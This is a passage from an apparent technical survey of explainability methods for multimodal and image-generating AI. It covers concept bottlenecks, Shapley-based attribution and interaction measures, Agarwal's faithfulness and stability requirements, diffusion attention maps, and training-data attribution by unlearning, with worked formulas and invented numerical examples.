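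Yang also thinks that making everything readable is not an option. A space of $d$ dimensions can hold only $d$ perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with $d$. Large models use this to represent far more ideas than they have dimensions. If each direction had to have one clean meaning, a model could represent only about $d$ ideas. Steerling-8B itself fits almost 135,000 concept directions into 4,096 dimensions, so they can't all be perpendicular, and pushing one must disturb others slightly.

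The Rashomon problem is also only partly solved. Guide Labs argues that fixing the concepts in advance means every training run produces explanations in the same vocabulary. That is an improvement over methods that discover new features each time. But the explanations from two runs could still differ on whether "medical imaging" pushed the model towards "fracture".

### What a multimodal version would have to show

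Steerling-8B reads and writes only text. The 2024 image generators had a bottleneck but a far smaller vocabulary. Combining the two is not straightforward, because several parts of Steerling's method depend on words.

The library is the first of these. Atlas could build concepts from tags because a passage about elections usually contains words about elections. A picture also has properties that people have no ready word for, such as the exact texture of a shadow on a lung. A visual library would need labels for regions as well as whole pictures, and radiologists or other specialists would have to confirm that the names fit. If unnamed concepts captured most of what matters in a scan, the sum would still be exact, but the doctor would learn very little from it.

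Masking would also need a new design. LLaVA's encoder mixes information between patches, so masking the visual token for the top-left corner leaves some information about that corner in the other 575 tokens. Developers would have to hide patches from the encoder itself throughout training before they could treat a hidden patch as a fair representation of missing information.

A concept bottleneck can handle an answer that depends on both the picture and the question, because the layers below it can combine the two before computing the concepts. But a score of 0.9 for the concept "red mug" doesn't show whether the model detected the colour in the picture or inferred it from the wording of the question. One test would be to keep the question and swap in a photograph of a blue mug. The "red mug" concept should switch off, and the answer should change by the amount that the sum of the concepts'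 contributions predicts.

An image generator raises a further difficulty because it has no final list of word scores to split up. A concept that matters at step 10 of the denoising may affect the final image only through the later steps. The developers would need to show that a concept's contribution at each step predicts visible changes in the final image.

Anyone who wants to know how much the bottleneck reduces performance should train two multimodal models on the same data with the same computing power, one with the bottleneck and one without. People outside the company should measure the results, including the share of each output that comes from named concepts alone.

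## The view that attribution still works if it measures how inputs combine

Most people who need an explanation are working with a model someone else trained. They can't rebuild it around named concepts, but they can use attribution, which needs no retraining. Agarwal (2025), in *Rethinking Explainability in the Era of Multimodal AI*, accepts that existing heat maps mislead people about multimodal models, but blames the practice of explaining each input separately. On this view, the old tests still apply, so an explanation should be faithful and shouldn't change when nothing important has changed. But researchers need to rebuild the methods to measure how the image and text combine.

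### Two tidy heat maps and an ignored X-ray

Agarwal imagines a medical model that takes a chest X-ray and a patient's notes and concludes that the patient has pneumonia. The usual tools would produce a heat map over the hazy parts of the lungs and, separately, highlight words in the notes such as "cough". Both would look right to a doctor. But "cough" often accompanies pneumonia in the training data, so the model may have learned to rely on that word and ignore the X-ray. The two explanations could look the same whether or not the model used the X-ray, so a doctor might well believe that it had found evidence in the scan.

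An image can have little or no effect on a model's output and still get a tidy heat map, because software commonly rescales each map so that its highest score has the brightest colour. The scores for the X-ray might all be a thousandth of the score for "cough", but two maps on separate scales would not show this.

Kibria, Lafond and Arslan (2025), in *Decoding the Multimodal Maze*, reviewed 55 publications from 2020 to early 2024 on explaining attention-based models, most of them multimodal or generative. Many of the studies explained only some of the inputs, or each input in isolation. Attention weights were the most common kind of explanation, at 34.6% of the total. Researchers mostly judged explanations by looking at examples. Of the 26 uses of an objective measure that the review counted, 15 measured faithfulness alone and none measured the interaction between inputs. The count of 15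 is too high, because the review's faithfulness category includes scores such as BLEU. BLEU counts the word sequences that a generated explanation shares with one written by a person, which is closer to what Jacovi and Goldberg call plausibility.

An earlier review, *Multimodal Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Rodis, Sardianos and colleagues, 2023), listed what a multimodal explanation has to add: which input mattered most, which features mattered within each input, and how the model combined the inputs.

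### Turning a sentence into a number

To apply attribution to a written answer, one must first choose a score to divide up. The easiest choice is the score of a single token. *Real Images, Worse Judgments* (2026) uses the logit, or raw score, of the next token the model would write. *Tracing the Evidence*, by Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), scores a whole response by the logarithm of its probability, which is the sum of the logarithms for its tokens. They hide part of the input and recompute the probability of exactly the same wording. Long responses have low probabilities, so when they test explanations they average the logarithms over the tokens and convert the average back from a logarithm. If an answer's two tokens have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, the whole answer has a probability of 0.36, and the averaged score is 0.6.

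A total attribution for the whole sentence can hide how much each input matters to a particular word. In "The fracture is in the left wrist", the X-ray matters a great deal to "left" and hardly at all to "the". Someone who doubts that it is the left wrist should compute the attribution for "left" alone.

Even then, the image may have influenced the word indirectly. The model takes its own earlier words as input, so the image can affect an early word, which then affects a later one. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, an officer's cap in the image was important evidence. The cap ranked 164th among 176 image patches when they measured only direct contributions to the answer, but second when they added up every path through the intermediate words, such as "wearing" and "badge".

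### Gradients and removal

A gradient measures how fast the score would change if one of the numbers in the input changed slightly. It describes only the immediate surroundings of the actual input, which is a problem if the model is already so sure of its answer that small changes make no difference. Integrated gradients avoid this by starting from a baseline, an input that should contain no information, and averaging the gradient on the way to the real input:

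$$\text{IG}_k = (e_k - e'_k)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(e' + a(e - e')\big)}{\partial e_k}\, da$$

$F$ is the model's score, $e$ holds the vectors of the real input, $e'$ holds those of the baseline, and $a$ is the fraction of the distance covered. Steerling-8B's software uses a similar method with a mask token as its baseline. In *Real Images, Worse Judgments*, the baseline is a black picture with padding tokens in place of the user's words, and the software takes eight steps. It then adds up the absolute scores separately for text tokens and image tokens to show each group's share of the total. Because the scores are absolute, evidence against the answer counts the same as evidence for it.

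The gradient of a sentence's total log-probability is the sum of the gradients of its tokens' log-probabilities. Integrated gradients can capture an effect that depends on both the image and the text, because both inputs move away from the baseline together. But they produce one score per token, and a high score could come from the token alone or from its combination with something else.

Another method, by Chefer and colleagues, combines gradients with attention. As Kibria and colleagues describe it, the method weights each attention map by its gradient and carries the resulting scores from layer to layer, including the layers that combine text and image. The scores can therefore include a word's influence through part of the image, which separate maps can't show.

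Removal methods, which are simpler, hide or change part of the input, run the model again and compare the scores. When the output is a sentence, they usually measure how far the log-probability of the original response falls.

Comparing a model's accuracy with and without an input can misrepresent whether the model used that input, as Parcalabescu and Frank (2022) explain in *MM-SHAP*. Suppose a model correctly classifies a caption about a cat and a photo of a dog as a mismatch. If the photo is removed, the model will still output "mismatch", which will still be correct. Accuracy doesn't drop, which suggests that the model didn't use the photo, even if it had compared the photo with the caption. Accuracy also can't show that a model used the photo but misinterpreted it, because the answer is wrong with or without the photo.

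### Shapley values, with two invented examples

Removing things one at a time has a further problem, because the result depends on what else is present. Shapley values, which come from game theory, deal with this by averaging. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a fair way to divide a payout among players who earned it together. Here the players are parts of the input, and the payout $v(S)$ is the model's score when only the parts in the set $S$ are present. With $N$ parts in all, the share of part $i$ is

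$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(N-|S|-1)!}{N!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The term in square brackets is the change in score from adding part $i$ to a set that doesn't contain it, and the fraction weights the sets so that every order of adding the parts counts equally. The shares add up to the difference between the score with all parts present and the score with none, and a part that never changes the score gets a share of zero.

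If the only parts are "the image" and "the text", there are just two orders, and four runs of the model are enough:

$$\phi_{\text{image}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(\text{image}) - v(\text{neither})\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(\text{both}) - v(\text{text})\big]$$

The same four runs also give the interaction, which is whatever remains when the separate effects don't add up to the joint one:

$$\Delta = v(\text{both}) - v(\text{image}) - v(\text{text}) + v(\text{neither})$$

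Suppose someone shows a model a photo of a green banana and asks what colour the banana is, and the model answers "yellow". Someone else shows it a photo of a kitchen with a red mug and asks "Is the mug red?", and it answers "yes". The scores below are the probabilities of those two answers, and all the numbers are invented.

| | Banana: "yellow" | Mug: "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Neither input | 0.10 | 0.50 |
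| Image only | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| Text only | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Both | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| Shapley share of the image | 0.035 | 0.225 |
| Shapley share of the text | 0.685 | 0.225 |
| Interaction | −0.03 | 0.45 |

For the banana, the image adds 0.05 if it comes before the text and 0.02 if it comes after, an average of 0.035. The text adds 0.70 if it comes first and 0.67 if it comes second, an average of 0.685. The image hardly mattered, because the model would have said "yellow" without it. A heat map over the banana would therefore be misleading, even if it followed the outline closely.

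The mug example is different because adding only the photo or only the question to an empty input doesn't change the score, but adding both raises it by 0.45. A method that varies one input at a time from the empty baseline would therefore find no effect. Starting from the full input and removing one part at a time does detect the effect, but each removal lowers the score by 0.45, so the two losses add up to twice the real change.

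Shapley values divide the 0.45 equally, but the shares don't show that the model needed both inputs. A model that scored 0.725 with either input alone and 0.95 with both would have the same shares of 0.225, but its interaction would be zero. An explanation of how the inputs combine therefore has to include the interaction as well.

*MultiSHAP* (2025) applies the interaction formula to pairs of one word and one image patch, averaging over different selections of the other words and patches. A positive value means the pair contributes more together than separately, as "red" and the patch containing the mug should. A negative value means they conflict or repeat the same information.

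The size of an interaction also depends on the scale of the score. If the four probabilities were 0.10, 0.20, 0.40 and 0.80, the interaction would be 0.30. On a logarithmic scale it would be zero, because the image doubles the probability whether or not the text is there. *Quantifying Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Glioma Survival Prediction via InterSHAP* (2026) uses the raw log-risk from a model that predicts the survival of brain tumour patients from tissue slides and gene activity, because converting log-risk to risk would itself create interactions. It reports evidence that the model largely adds the two signals, so a model with several inputs doesn't necessarily combine them in a complicated way.

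### Measuring how much models rely on text

When each token is a separate player, the same method produces a heat map that scores words and image patches on a single scale. Parcalabescu and Frank add up the absolute values for each kind of input to find the text's percentage of the total. In their 2022 tests of six models, CLIP used the image and text about equally, one model relied more on the image, and the four versions of another relied more on the text. Those models scored or classified pairs of images and text. *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2024) studied models that write text, and found that the text contributed more than the image in every model and task it tested. The image contributed significantly more when the models wrote explanations than when they wrote answers.

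A large share for the text isn't necessarily a fault, since a model can't answer a question that it hasn't received. Mesa-Cucalon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?*, ask something narrower: how strongly does each token pull the answer towards what the model would have said without the picture? They write $p_{\text{LM}}$ for the model's probabilities over the answer options given only the text, and $p_S$ for its probabilities given only the tokens in $S$. The payout is

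$$v(S) = \text{KL}(p_{\text{LM}} \,\|\, p_{\emptyset}) - \text{KL}(p_{\text{LM}} \,\|\, p_S)$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another and is zero when they are identical. A positive Shapley value means a token pulled the model towards its text-only answer. The researchers average these values over the text and over the image and combine them into a score for language prior bias. An image lowers the score only if it pulls the model away from the text-only answer.

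They tested nine models on pictures that contradict common sense. Of the answers in the tenth of cases with the lowest bias scores, 96% were right, compared with only 15% in the tenth with the highest. The benchmark partly guarantees this result, because its designers chose questions whose common-sense answer is wrong. On two sets of more ordinary questions, the score predicted one model's errors only moderately well. A randomly chosen wrong answer had a higher bias score than a randomly chosen right one about 63% or 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

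A training experiment is more persuasive. Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues added the bias score to the training loss of eight models, using the four runs from the worked examples, and trained them on a different dataset. Accuracy on the common-sense benchmark rose by an average of 4.5 percentage points compared with the same training without the score, and seven of the eight models improved. This suggests that the score measures something that affects the answers. However, the experiments cover only yes/no questions. The researchers have proposed a version for free text but have not tested it.

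Yuan and colleagues use the four runs to correct a bias toward text. They found that existing methods rank text too high when words and patches compete in one list. In one example, a model correctly counted two dogs, but two methods put no image patches among their ten highest-ranked tokens, while ranking option letters and punctuation highly. Their method, VTRACE, first adds up the direct and indirect paths between tokens. It then calculates Shapley shares for the whole image and the whole text, and rescales the patch scores so that they add up to the image's share.

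To test VTRACE's ranking, the researchers restored the highest-ranked tokens first and measured how quickly the original response became likely again. VTRACE scored 0.610 on average, where higher is better. It scored 0.602 without the rescaling and 0.470 without the indirect paths. For a model that reasons in several steps, following the image's influence through the written text evidently matters much more than getting the overall balance right.

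### Agarwal's three requirements

Agarwal wants any multimodal explanation to meet three requirements, whether it consists of heat maps, concepts or something else. Modality influence, the first of them, compares the explanation with what happens when someone replaces a whole input with a neutral one, such as a blank image. Let $x_{-m}$ be the input with modality $m$ replaced, $f$ the model's output and $E_m$ the explanation for that modality:

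$$\Delta f_m = |f(x) - f(x_{-m})|, \qquad \Delta E_m = \|E_m(x) - E_m(x_{-m})\|, \qquad \Delta E_m \ge \alpha_m \Delta f_m - \beta_m$$

The constants $\alpha_m$ and $\beta_m$ set how closely changes in the explanation must match changes in the model's output. If blanking the X-ray ruins the model's diagnosis, the explanation of the X-ray must also change a lot.

Agarwal also says that if blanking the X-ray doesn't change the model's output, the explanation should hardly change either. The inequality doesn't enforce this. When the model ignores the X-ray, $\Delta f_m$ is zero and the right-hand side is zero or negative, so any heat map satisfies it, including the misleading one over the lungs. The requirement also needs an upper limit on how much the explanation can change.

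Replacing one input at a time can also miss information that appears twice. Suppose the notes already report what the X-ray shows, and the model gives pneumonia a score of 0.10 with neither input and 0.90 with either or both. Removing either one alone leaves the score at 0.90, so the model appears to have used neither. Running the model on all four combinations gives each input a share of 0.40 and an interaction of −0.80, and the negative interaction is a clear sign that the inputs duplicate each other.

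Synergistic faithfulness is an old pair of tests that Agarwal applies to each kind of input in turn. Keeping only the parts of modality $m$ that the explanation highlights should leave the output almost unchanged, and removing only those parts should change it substantially:

$$|f(x) - f(x_m^{\text{keep}})| \le \epsilon_m^{\text{keep}}, \qquad |f(x) - f(x_m^{\text{remove}})| \ge \epsilon_m^{\text{remove}}$$

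These tests catch the misleading X-ray map. If someone covers the highlighted parts of the lungs, the model still diagnoses pneumonia, so the map fails the removal test. But an accurate blank map would also fail, because removing parts of an image that the model ignores doesn't change the output. Agarwal's rule would need an exception for inputs that the model doesn't use.

Unified stability requires that small changes to the input cause only small changes to the explanation. One condition covers changes that keep the meaning of an input the same, such as swapping a word for a synonym, which turns $x_m$ into $x'_m$ and the whole input into $x'$. The other covers the effect of a tiny change $\eta_m$ in one modality on the explanation for another modality, $n$:

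$$\|E_m(x) - E_m(x')\| \le L'_m \|x_m - x'_m\|, \qquad \|E_n(x_1, \dots, x_m + \eta_m, \dots) - E_n(x)\| \le L_{n,m}\|\eta_m\|$$

The constants $L$ limit how fast an explanation may change. In Agarwal's example, a model captions a photo of a white dog beside a bicycle. A slight change to the photo leaves the caption the same, but in the list of concepts meant to explain it, "memes" now ranks above "puppy" and "labrador". An explanation that never changed would be perfectly stable, so stability is useful only in a method that also passes the faithfulness tests.

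### Predicting failures from the cues a model relies on

If attribution captures something real about a model, it should help people predict the model's mistakes. In *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, Mohammad and Younis (2026) tested this with edited pictures, to find out how much a model relies on a cue, such as the surrounding scene or writing in the image, when it answers questions like "Is there a keyboard?"

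To measure reliance on the scene, they erase an object, fill in the gap with plausible background and leave the things that usually accompany it. A desk with a mouse and a monitor suggests a keyboard even when there isn't one. But a model might say "yes" simply because it says "yes" to most things, or because the editing left a smudge. They therefore ask about an unrelated absent object, such as a giraffe, in the same edited picture. Reliance on the cue is the difference between the two error rates:

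$$R = \Pr[\text{wrong} \mid \text{misleading case}] - \Pr[\text{wrong} \mid \text{control case}]$$

In the test of writing, the researchers paste the name of an absent object into each picture, and as a control they paste the name of the object shown. Each measurement uses 100 pictures.

The results predicted which models would fail on photographs containing real handwritten stickers. The rank correlation between reliance and the stickers' effect was 0.93 across nine models not used to design the measure, and 0.76 across all 30. Reliance on the scene also predicted which models would report absent objects in unedited photographs, with a correlation of 0.78, although this came from the 18 models used to design the measure. On a third benchmark, a model's general tendency to say "yes" was a better predictor than reliance.

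Mohammad and Younis then used the measure to choose between models. To predict a model's error in a new setting, they multiply its reliance on each cue by how often that cue misleads there, then add the results to the model's ordinary error. For example, model A might have an ordinary error of 5% and a reliance of 30% on a single cue, while model B has 10% and 4%. If the cue misleads on one question in ten, the predicted errors are 8% for A and 10.4% for B. If it misleads on eight in ten, the predicted errors rise to 29% for A and 13.2% for B, which makes B the better choice.

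The researchers registered their predictions before testing on new images in which 80% of the questions were misleading. On two image collections, the model they selected made errors on 18.8% of questions, compared with 30.4% for the model with the lowest ordinary error. On a third collection, COCO, the method made no clear improvement (6.4% against 6.6%), contrary to their prediction. Nearly all the models handled the misleading questions well there.

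This is good evidence that measurements from edited inputs can help predict a model's behavior in new cases, which Rudin's principle about trust requires. However, it describes the model's general tendencies and doesn't explain any single answer. The prediction formula also adds the effects of different cues, so it would not account for the extra harm if a misleading scene and a misleading label did more harm together than the sum of their separate effects.

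### Baselines, cost, strange inputs and the missing "how"

Every method here that removes part of the input has to put something in its place. Parcalabescu and Frank (2022) set the pixels of hidden patches to zero, Yuan and colleagues use the vector of a padding token, and Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues stop the model from attending to the hidden positions. This choice of baseline can decide the result. Suppose someone asks "Is the lamp off?" about a photo of an unlit lamp, and the model says "yes". A black picture would probably also produce "yes", so the image would get almost no credit, even if the model had used the lamp's appearance to answer. No baseline is neutral for every question. The practical remedy is to try several and distrust any finding that appears with only one.

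Computation time is becoming less of a problem. A question of ten words and LLaVA-1.5's 576 visual tokens form $2^{586}$ possible subsets, too many to compute exact Shapley values for every token, so researchers group patches together and sample some of the subsets. Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues' reference calculation still needed 1,500 runs of the model and 23 seconds per question. They then trained a small network to estimate the values from two runs, in 0.13 seconds. The network's overall bias scores correlated at about 0.99 with the reference, but this doesn't measure how well it reproduces the heat map over individual tokens.

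Interactions are harder to estimate from samples. *Multimodal Information Interactions Bottleneck for Multimodal Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) reports that on datasets of 686 and 138 examples, the estimates varied too much to compare training methods, even with 15 repetitions.

Ordinary vision-language models weren't trained on masked inputs, as Steerling-8B was, so hiding part of a picture or removing words from a question may change the answer simply because the input is unfamiliar. Mohammad and Younis's approach seems the most careful, because they use the same edited picture for the misleading question and the control question about the scene. They also tested placebo edits on two models, and these moved the answers only about a tenth as much as erasing the object did.

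Rudin's complaint about the estate agent who points at the roof and the back garden applies to all these scores. The interaction of 0.45 shows that the answer depended on both the question and the photo of the kitchen, but not whether the model found the mug and checked its colour or answered "yes" because something in the kitchen was red. Painting the mug blue and leaving a red kettle beside it could settle this, but someone would first have to suspect that the kettle was affecting the answer.

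## Tracing a generated image to prompt words and training pictures

The attribution methods described so far divide up a score, such as the probability that a model answers "yes", but a finished picture has no obvious score to divide. Someone looking at a generated picture of a horse beside a red barn is more likely to ask which words in the prompt produced which parts of it, or which training images made it possible. Researchers have adapted attribution to both questions. Mapping words to parts of the picture takes little extra computation because the model already computes most of what is needed, while tracing a picture to its training images could until recently take hours.

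### One heat map per word

Stable Diffusion's cross-attention produces a map for each word in many layers and at every denoising step. Each layer also has several attention heads, which run the same mechanism in parallel with different learned weights. Each word therefore has many small maps, which can highlight different parts of the image.

Tang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *What the DAAM*, proposed adding them all up. Their method, DAAM, enlarges every map for word $k$ to the size of the picture and sums them over denoising steps $t$, layers $i$ and heads $h$:

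$$D_k[x,y] = \sum_{t}\sum_{i}\sum_{h} \tilde{F}^{(i,h)}_{t,k}[x,y]$$

Here $\tilde{F}$ is an enlarged map and $[x,y]$ is a pixel. To get an outline, the software keeps every pixel whose value is at least a chosen fraction of the map's highest value.

To test the outlines, Tang and colleagues drew their own by hand around the objects in 200 generated pictures. Half the prompts were ordinary captions, and half were captions with the nouns swapped to describe unlikely scenes. They scored each match by dividing the area the two outlines shared by the total area the two covered together. For common objects, the average score was 65% with ordinary captions and 61% with unlikely ones. Marking the entire picture as the object would have scored about 20%. People also rated the maps for individual words as roughly "good" for nouns, verbs and adjectives, but closer to "fair" for numerals and adverbs.

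Both tests score a map higher when it highlights the region a person would expect, so they mostly measure plausibility. A smaller experiment gives better evidence of faithfulness. The maps for adjectives spread far beyond the objects they described, which suggested that "red" in "red barn" might also affect the horse and the sky. When the researchers intervened by changing only the adjective and holding the scene's layout fixed, the whole picture changed, as the maps had predicted.

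DAAM also helped to investigate a common fault in Stable Diffusion, which tended to draw only one of the animals when given the prompt "a giraffe and a zebra". The heat maps of two related nouns like these overlapped more than those of unrelated nouns, and more when the picture was wrong. Developers can therefore investigate the overlap as a possible cause, although these findings don't prove that it causes the mistake. *Attend-and-Excite* and other methods change the attention maps to get missing objects into the picture.

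Summing attention across heads and denoising steps loses information, and two recent papers try to recover some of it. *Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation* (2026) points out that DAAM weights every attention head equally, and instead scores how strongly each head responds to a visual concept so that a map can favour the relevant heads. *Attention Dynamics in Diffusion Models* (2026) keeps the denoising steps separate and shows a word's attention over time beside its map at each step. A user can then see whether "barn" mattered early, when the layout forms, or only later.

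### Maps for diffusion transformers

Newer image generators such as Flux and Stable Diffusion 3 are diffusion transformers. They process the prompt tokens and the image patches in the same attention layers, and each layer updates both. By a late layer, the vector for "barn" also contains information from the other words and from the picture, so it's less clear what a map for "barn" means.

*ConceptAttention* (Helbling, Meral and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by adding tokens for concepts that the user chooses, such as "barn" and "sky". These tokens take in information from the image patches and from one another, but the patches and the prompt take in nothing from them, so the picture doesn't change. The method then compares each concept's output vector from the attention step with each patch's, and turns the similarities into a map.

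Helbling and colleagues tested the maps on real photographs, which they partly covered with noise and ran through Flux. On photographs with one main object, the maps' overlap with human outlines was 71%, compared with 60% for Flux's ordinary attention maps and 65% for DAAM on an older model. On photographs with several kinds of object, the figures were 51%, 27% and 11%, in the same order.

These maps are much sharper, but they show where the model represents a concept, not which prompt word put it there. For the prompt "a farmyard at dusk", ConceptAttention can produce a map for "barn", although that word isn't in the prompt. The concept tokens can't have caused anything in the picture, because the method prevents them from affecting it. Someone who wants to know how the word "farmyard" affected the picture has to change the prompt.

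### Changing the prompt and measuring what moves

Tang and colleagues rejected that approach for DAAM because even minor changes produced very different pictures in their pilot experiments. If deleting "red" also moves the horse to the other side of the barn, comparing the two pictures doesn't isolate the effect of "red".

Image-editing models are easier to test in this way because they start from an existing photograph that stays the same. *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE* (Dehghani, 2025) uses them to test gSMILE, a method that needs no access to the model's internals. Given the instruction "Transform the weather to make it snowing", gSMILE deletes different combinations of words and runs the model on each shortened instruction with the same photograph. It then measures how much each result differs from the original edit, using DINOv2, a network that turns images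 into vectors reflecting their content, and the Wasserstein distance, the least effort needed to rearrange one distribution into another.

Shortened instructions that stay close to the original count for more. If $\delta_j$ is the distance between the original instruction and version $j$, the weight of that version is

$$w_j = \exp\!\left(-\left(\frac{\delta_j}{\sigma}\right)^2\right)$$

The constant $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls. A version at a distance of half $\sigma$ has a weight of 0.78, while one at twice $\sigma$ has a weight of only 0.02. The software then fits a linear model $h_\theta$ that predicts how far the picture moved, $\Delta_j$, from a list $z_j$ of which words were present:

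$$\min_\theta \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J} w_j\,\big(h_\theta(z_j) - \Delta_j\big)^2$$

$J$ is the number of shortened instructions. Each word gets one coefficient, and a heat map over the instruction shows the coefficients. In Dehghani's example, "snowing" had by far the most influence. The model still produced snow when the instruction was cut to "to make snowing", but not when "snowing" was missing.

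Dehghani measured fidelity by how much of the variation in the pictures' movement the linear model reproduced, where 1 would be perfect. With 64 shortened versions of the snow instruction, the score was 0.72 for the editing model Instruct-Pix2Pix, 0.62 for Img2Img-Turbo and 0.13 for Diffusers-Inpaint. The 0.72 is uncertain because the score for the same model and instruction was 0.78 with 32 versions and 0.51 with 256. A linear model with eight adjustable numbers can fit 32 points partly by luck, so 0.51 is probably closer to the truth.

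To test stability, Dehghani added "###" to the end of ten instructions and compared the explanations before and after. The average overlap was 0.85 for all three models, including Diffusers-Inpaint, whose explanations hardly matched its behaviour. Another test, called accuracy, compared the heat maps with keywords that Dehghani had marked in advance as important. This measures plausibility, since the model may have relied on other words.

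The linear model gives each word a separate coefficient, so it can't express interactions between words. Measuring those would need more runs, and gSMILE already took about 20 minutes to explain one Instruct-Pix2Pix instruction using 60 versions of it. The coefficients also don't show where in the picture a word took effect. A sensible check would use DAAM to suggest where a word mattered and delete the word to find out whether it affected the picture.

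### Making a model forget its own picture

A prompt specifies only a small part of a generated picture. The words "red barn" don't describe the planks, the roof or the light, which the model learned from training images. In Rudin's example of interpretable reasoning, an estate agent justifies a price by showing the client comparable houses. Training-data attribution similarly tries to find comparable training pictures, but it doesn't show how the model calculated the result from them.

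Researchers call a set of training images influential if a model trained without it could no longer produce the generated picture. Checking this directly for every image would mean retraining the model each time, so all practical methods approximate influence.

One of the most accurate approximations reverses the problem. Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models*, describe a method that they had proposed the year before, attribution by unlearning. It makes the model forget the generated picture, then looks for training images that the model now reconstructs worse. In symbols, with $\hat{z}$ for the generated picture and its caption, and $z$ for a training image and its caption:

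$$\theta_{-\hat{z}} = \theta_0 + \frac{\alpha}{N}F^{-1}\nabla\mathcal{L}(\hat{z},\theta_0), \qquad \tau(\hat{z},z) = \mathcal{L}(z,\theta_{-\hat{z}}) - \mathcal{L}(z,\theta_0)$$

The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is the model's error in removing noise. Training normally changes the parameters $\theta_0$ to lower this error, but here a single step of size $\alpha/N$ raises it for the generated picture, where $N$ is the number of training images. The matrix $F$ estimates how much the rest of the model's knowledge depends on each parameter, and dividing by it makes the important parameters change less. The score $\tau$ is the rise in error on a training image. If the error rises from 0.100 to 0.112 on a photograph of a barn and from 0.100 to 0.101 on a photograph of a pizza, the barn ranks higher.

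This reasoning has a gap because the method shows that forgetting the output damages a training image, while the original question was whether losing the training image would damage the output. Serrà, Goswami and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Training Data Attribution in Diffusion Models via Mirrored Unlearning and Noise-Consistent Skew* that unlearning doesn't establish a causal relation, though earlier experiments found that the two effects are correlated.

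### The retraining test

Researchers can test a ranking of training images by removing the top-ranked ones, training a new model from scratch on the rest, and generating again from the same prompt and starting noise. If the ranking was right, the new model should have a higher error on the original picture and should produce a different one.

The test depends on separately trained models turning the same noise into similar pictures. When Serrà and colleagues removed a random 40% of the training images and trained a new model from scratch, its pictures were strikingly similar to the old ones. A large change after removing a few hundred chosen images is therefore good evidence that those images mattered. This is a stronger test of faithfulness than most explanations of vision-language models face, because it changes the supposed cause and observes the effect.

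It also takes a lot of computation, and so does unlearning, which has to measure the model's error on every training image for each new query. With 100,000 training images, one query took 2.28 hours. Wang and colleagues point out that image services typically charge 5 to 10 cents per picture, so explaining a picture could cost far more than making it.

### From hours to milliseconds

Wang and colleagues solve this by running the slow method many times in advance and training a small network to imitate its rankings. They generated 5,000 pictures, found the 10,000 most similar training images for each, and ranked those by unlearning. The small network learned to turn a picture and its caption into a vector, so that a generated picture's vector lies close to the vectors of its influential training images. The training set's vectors need to be computed only once. After that, explaining a new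 picture takes a similarity search of 18.7 milliseconds, which is about 440,000 times faster than unlearning. Generating the picture took much longer, at 21.5 seconds.

They ran the retraining test on 110 generated pictures. The table shows how much the error on the old picture rose, in thousandths.

| How the removed images were chosen | Time per query | 500 removed | 4,000 removed |
|---|---|---|---|
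| At random | | 3.51 | 3.47 |
| Similarity search, before training the network | 18.6 ms | 4.88 | 8.02 |
| Similarity search, after training the network | 18.7 ms | 5.28 | 9.35 |
| Unlearning (improved version) | 2.28 hours | 5.83 | 10.70 |

With 4,000 images removed, the trained search achieved about 81% of unlearning's effect beyond chance, and ordinary similarity achieved about 63%. Learning from the slow method therefore helped, but looking for similar pictures worked fairly well without it.

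The evidence is weaker for Stable Diffusion, because retraining it repeatedly would cost too much. Wang and colleagues could only check whether the fast search agreed with unlearning, using 100,000 candidate images per query from a collection of 400 million. If unlearning is wrong at that scale, the fast search will reproduce its mistakes. On the smaller model, image features mattered most for imitating unlearning, but on Stable Diffusion the imitation failed without text features, so unlearning may have mistakenly favoured images with similar captions.

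Liu, Serrà and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution*, object that a change in error isn't really what people want explained. A model's error can change without a matching change in its pictures. They therefore ask how removing training image $z_i$ would change the direction in which the model pushes a noisy version of the generated picture:

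$$\tau(z_i;\hat{z}) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert s_\theta(\hat{x}_{\sigma,n}) - s_{\theta\setminus i}(\hat{x}_{\sigma,n}) \rVert^2\,\right]$$

Here $\hat{x}_{\sigma,n}$ is the generated picture with noise $n$ of strength $\sigma$ added, $s_\theta$ is the direction the existing model would push it, and $s_{\theta\setminus i}$ is the direction for a model trained without $z_i$. Their method, TID, estimates the difference from gradients, without retraining. These gradients measure how the output responds to changes in the model's parameters rather than its input. A second method, TIDE, approximates TID's rankings from the diffusion model's internal activity in milliseconds.

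Liu and colleagues compared the methods by retraining small models on three collections of images. A score of 0.5 means that removing the chosen images had no more effect than removing the same number at random, and a score of 1 means that the two effects were completely distinct. DINO uses ordinary image similarity, and MUCS is Serrà and colleagues' version of unlearning.

| Method | CIFAR-10 (no prompts) | ArtBench-10 (style labels) | MS-COCO (captions) |
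|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | 0.631 | 0.567 | 0.731 |
| MUCS | 0.870 | 0.850 | 0.738 |
| TID | 0.835 | 0.889 | 0.783 |
| TIDE | 0.858 | 0.850 | 0.748 |

On the first two collections, similarity is clearly a poor substitute for influence. On MS-COCO, the only one with written captions, DINO did almost as well as MUCS and TIDE, with differences smaller than the margin of error. Wang and colleagues found a clearer advantage for unlearning on similar data, but they used a different model and measure. It is still uncertain how much better these methods are than a similarity search for large text-to-image systems.

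The experiments support Liu and colleagues' objection to measuring error. On CIFAR-10, TID's score fell from 0.835 to 0.757 when they used the training error instead of the model's output. It fell by about as much when they added different random noise to each image they compared, because some of the apparent differences between images then came from the noise.

### Separating subject, style and background

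A single ranking of training images doesn't show what each one contributed. A generated woodcut-style picture of a horse may get its subject from photographs and its style from prints, and an artist may care only about the style.

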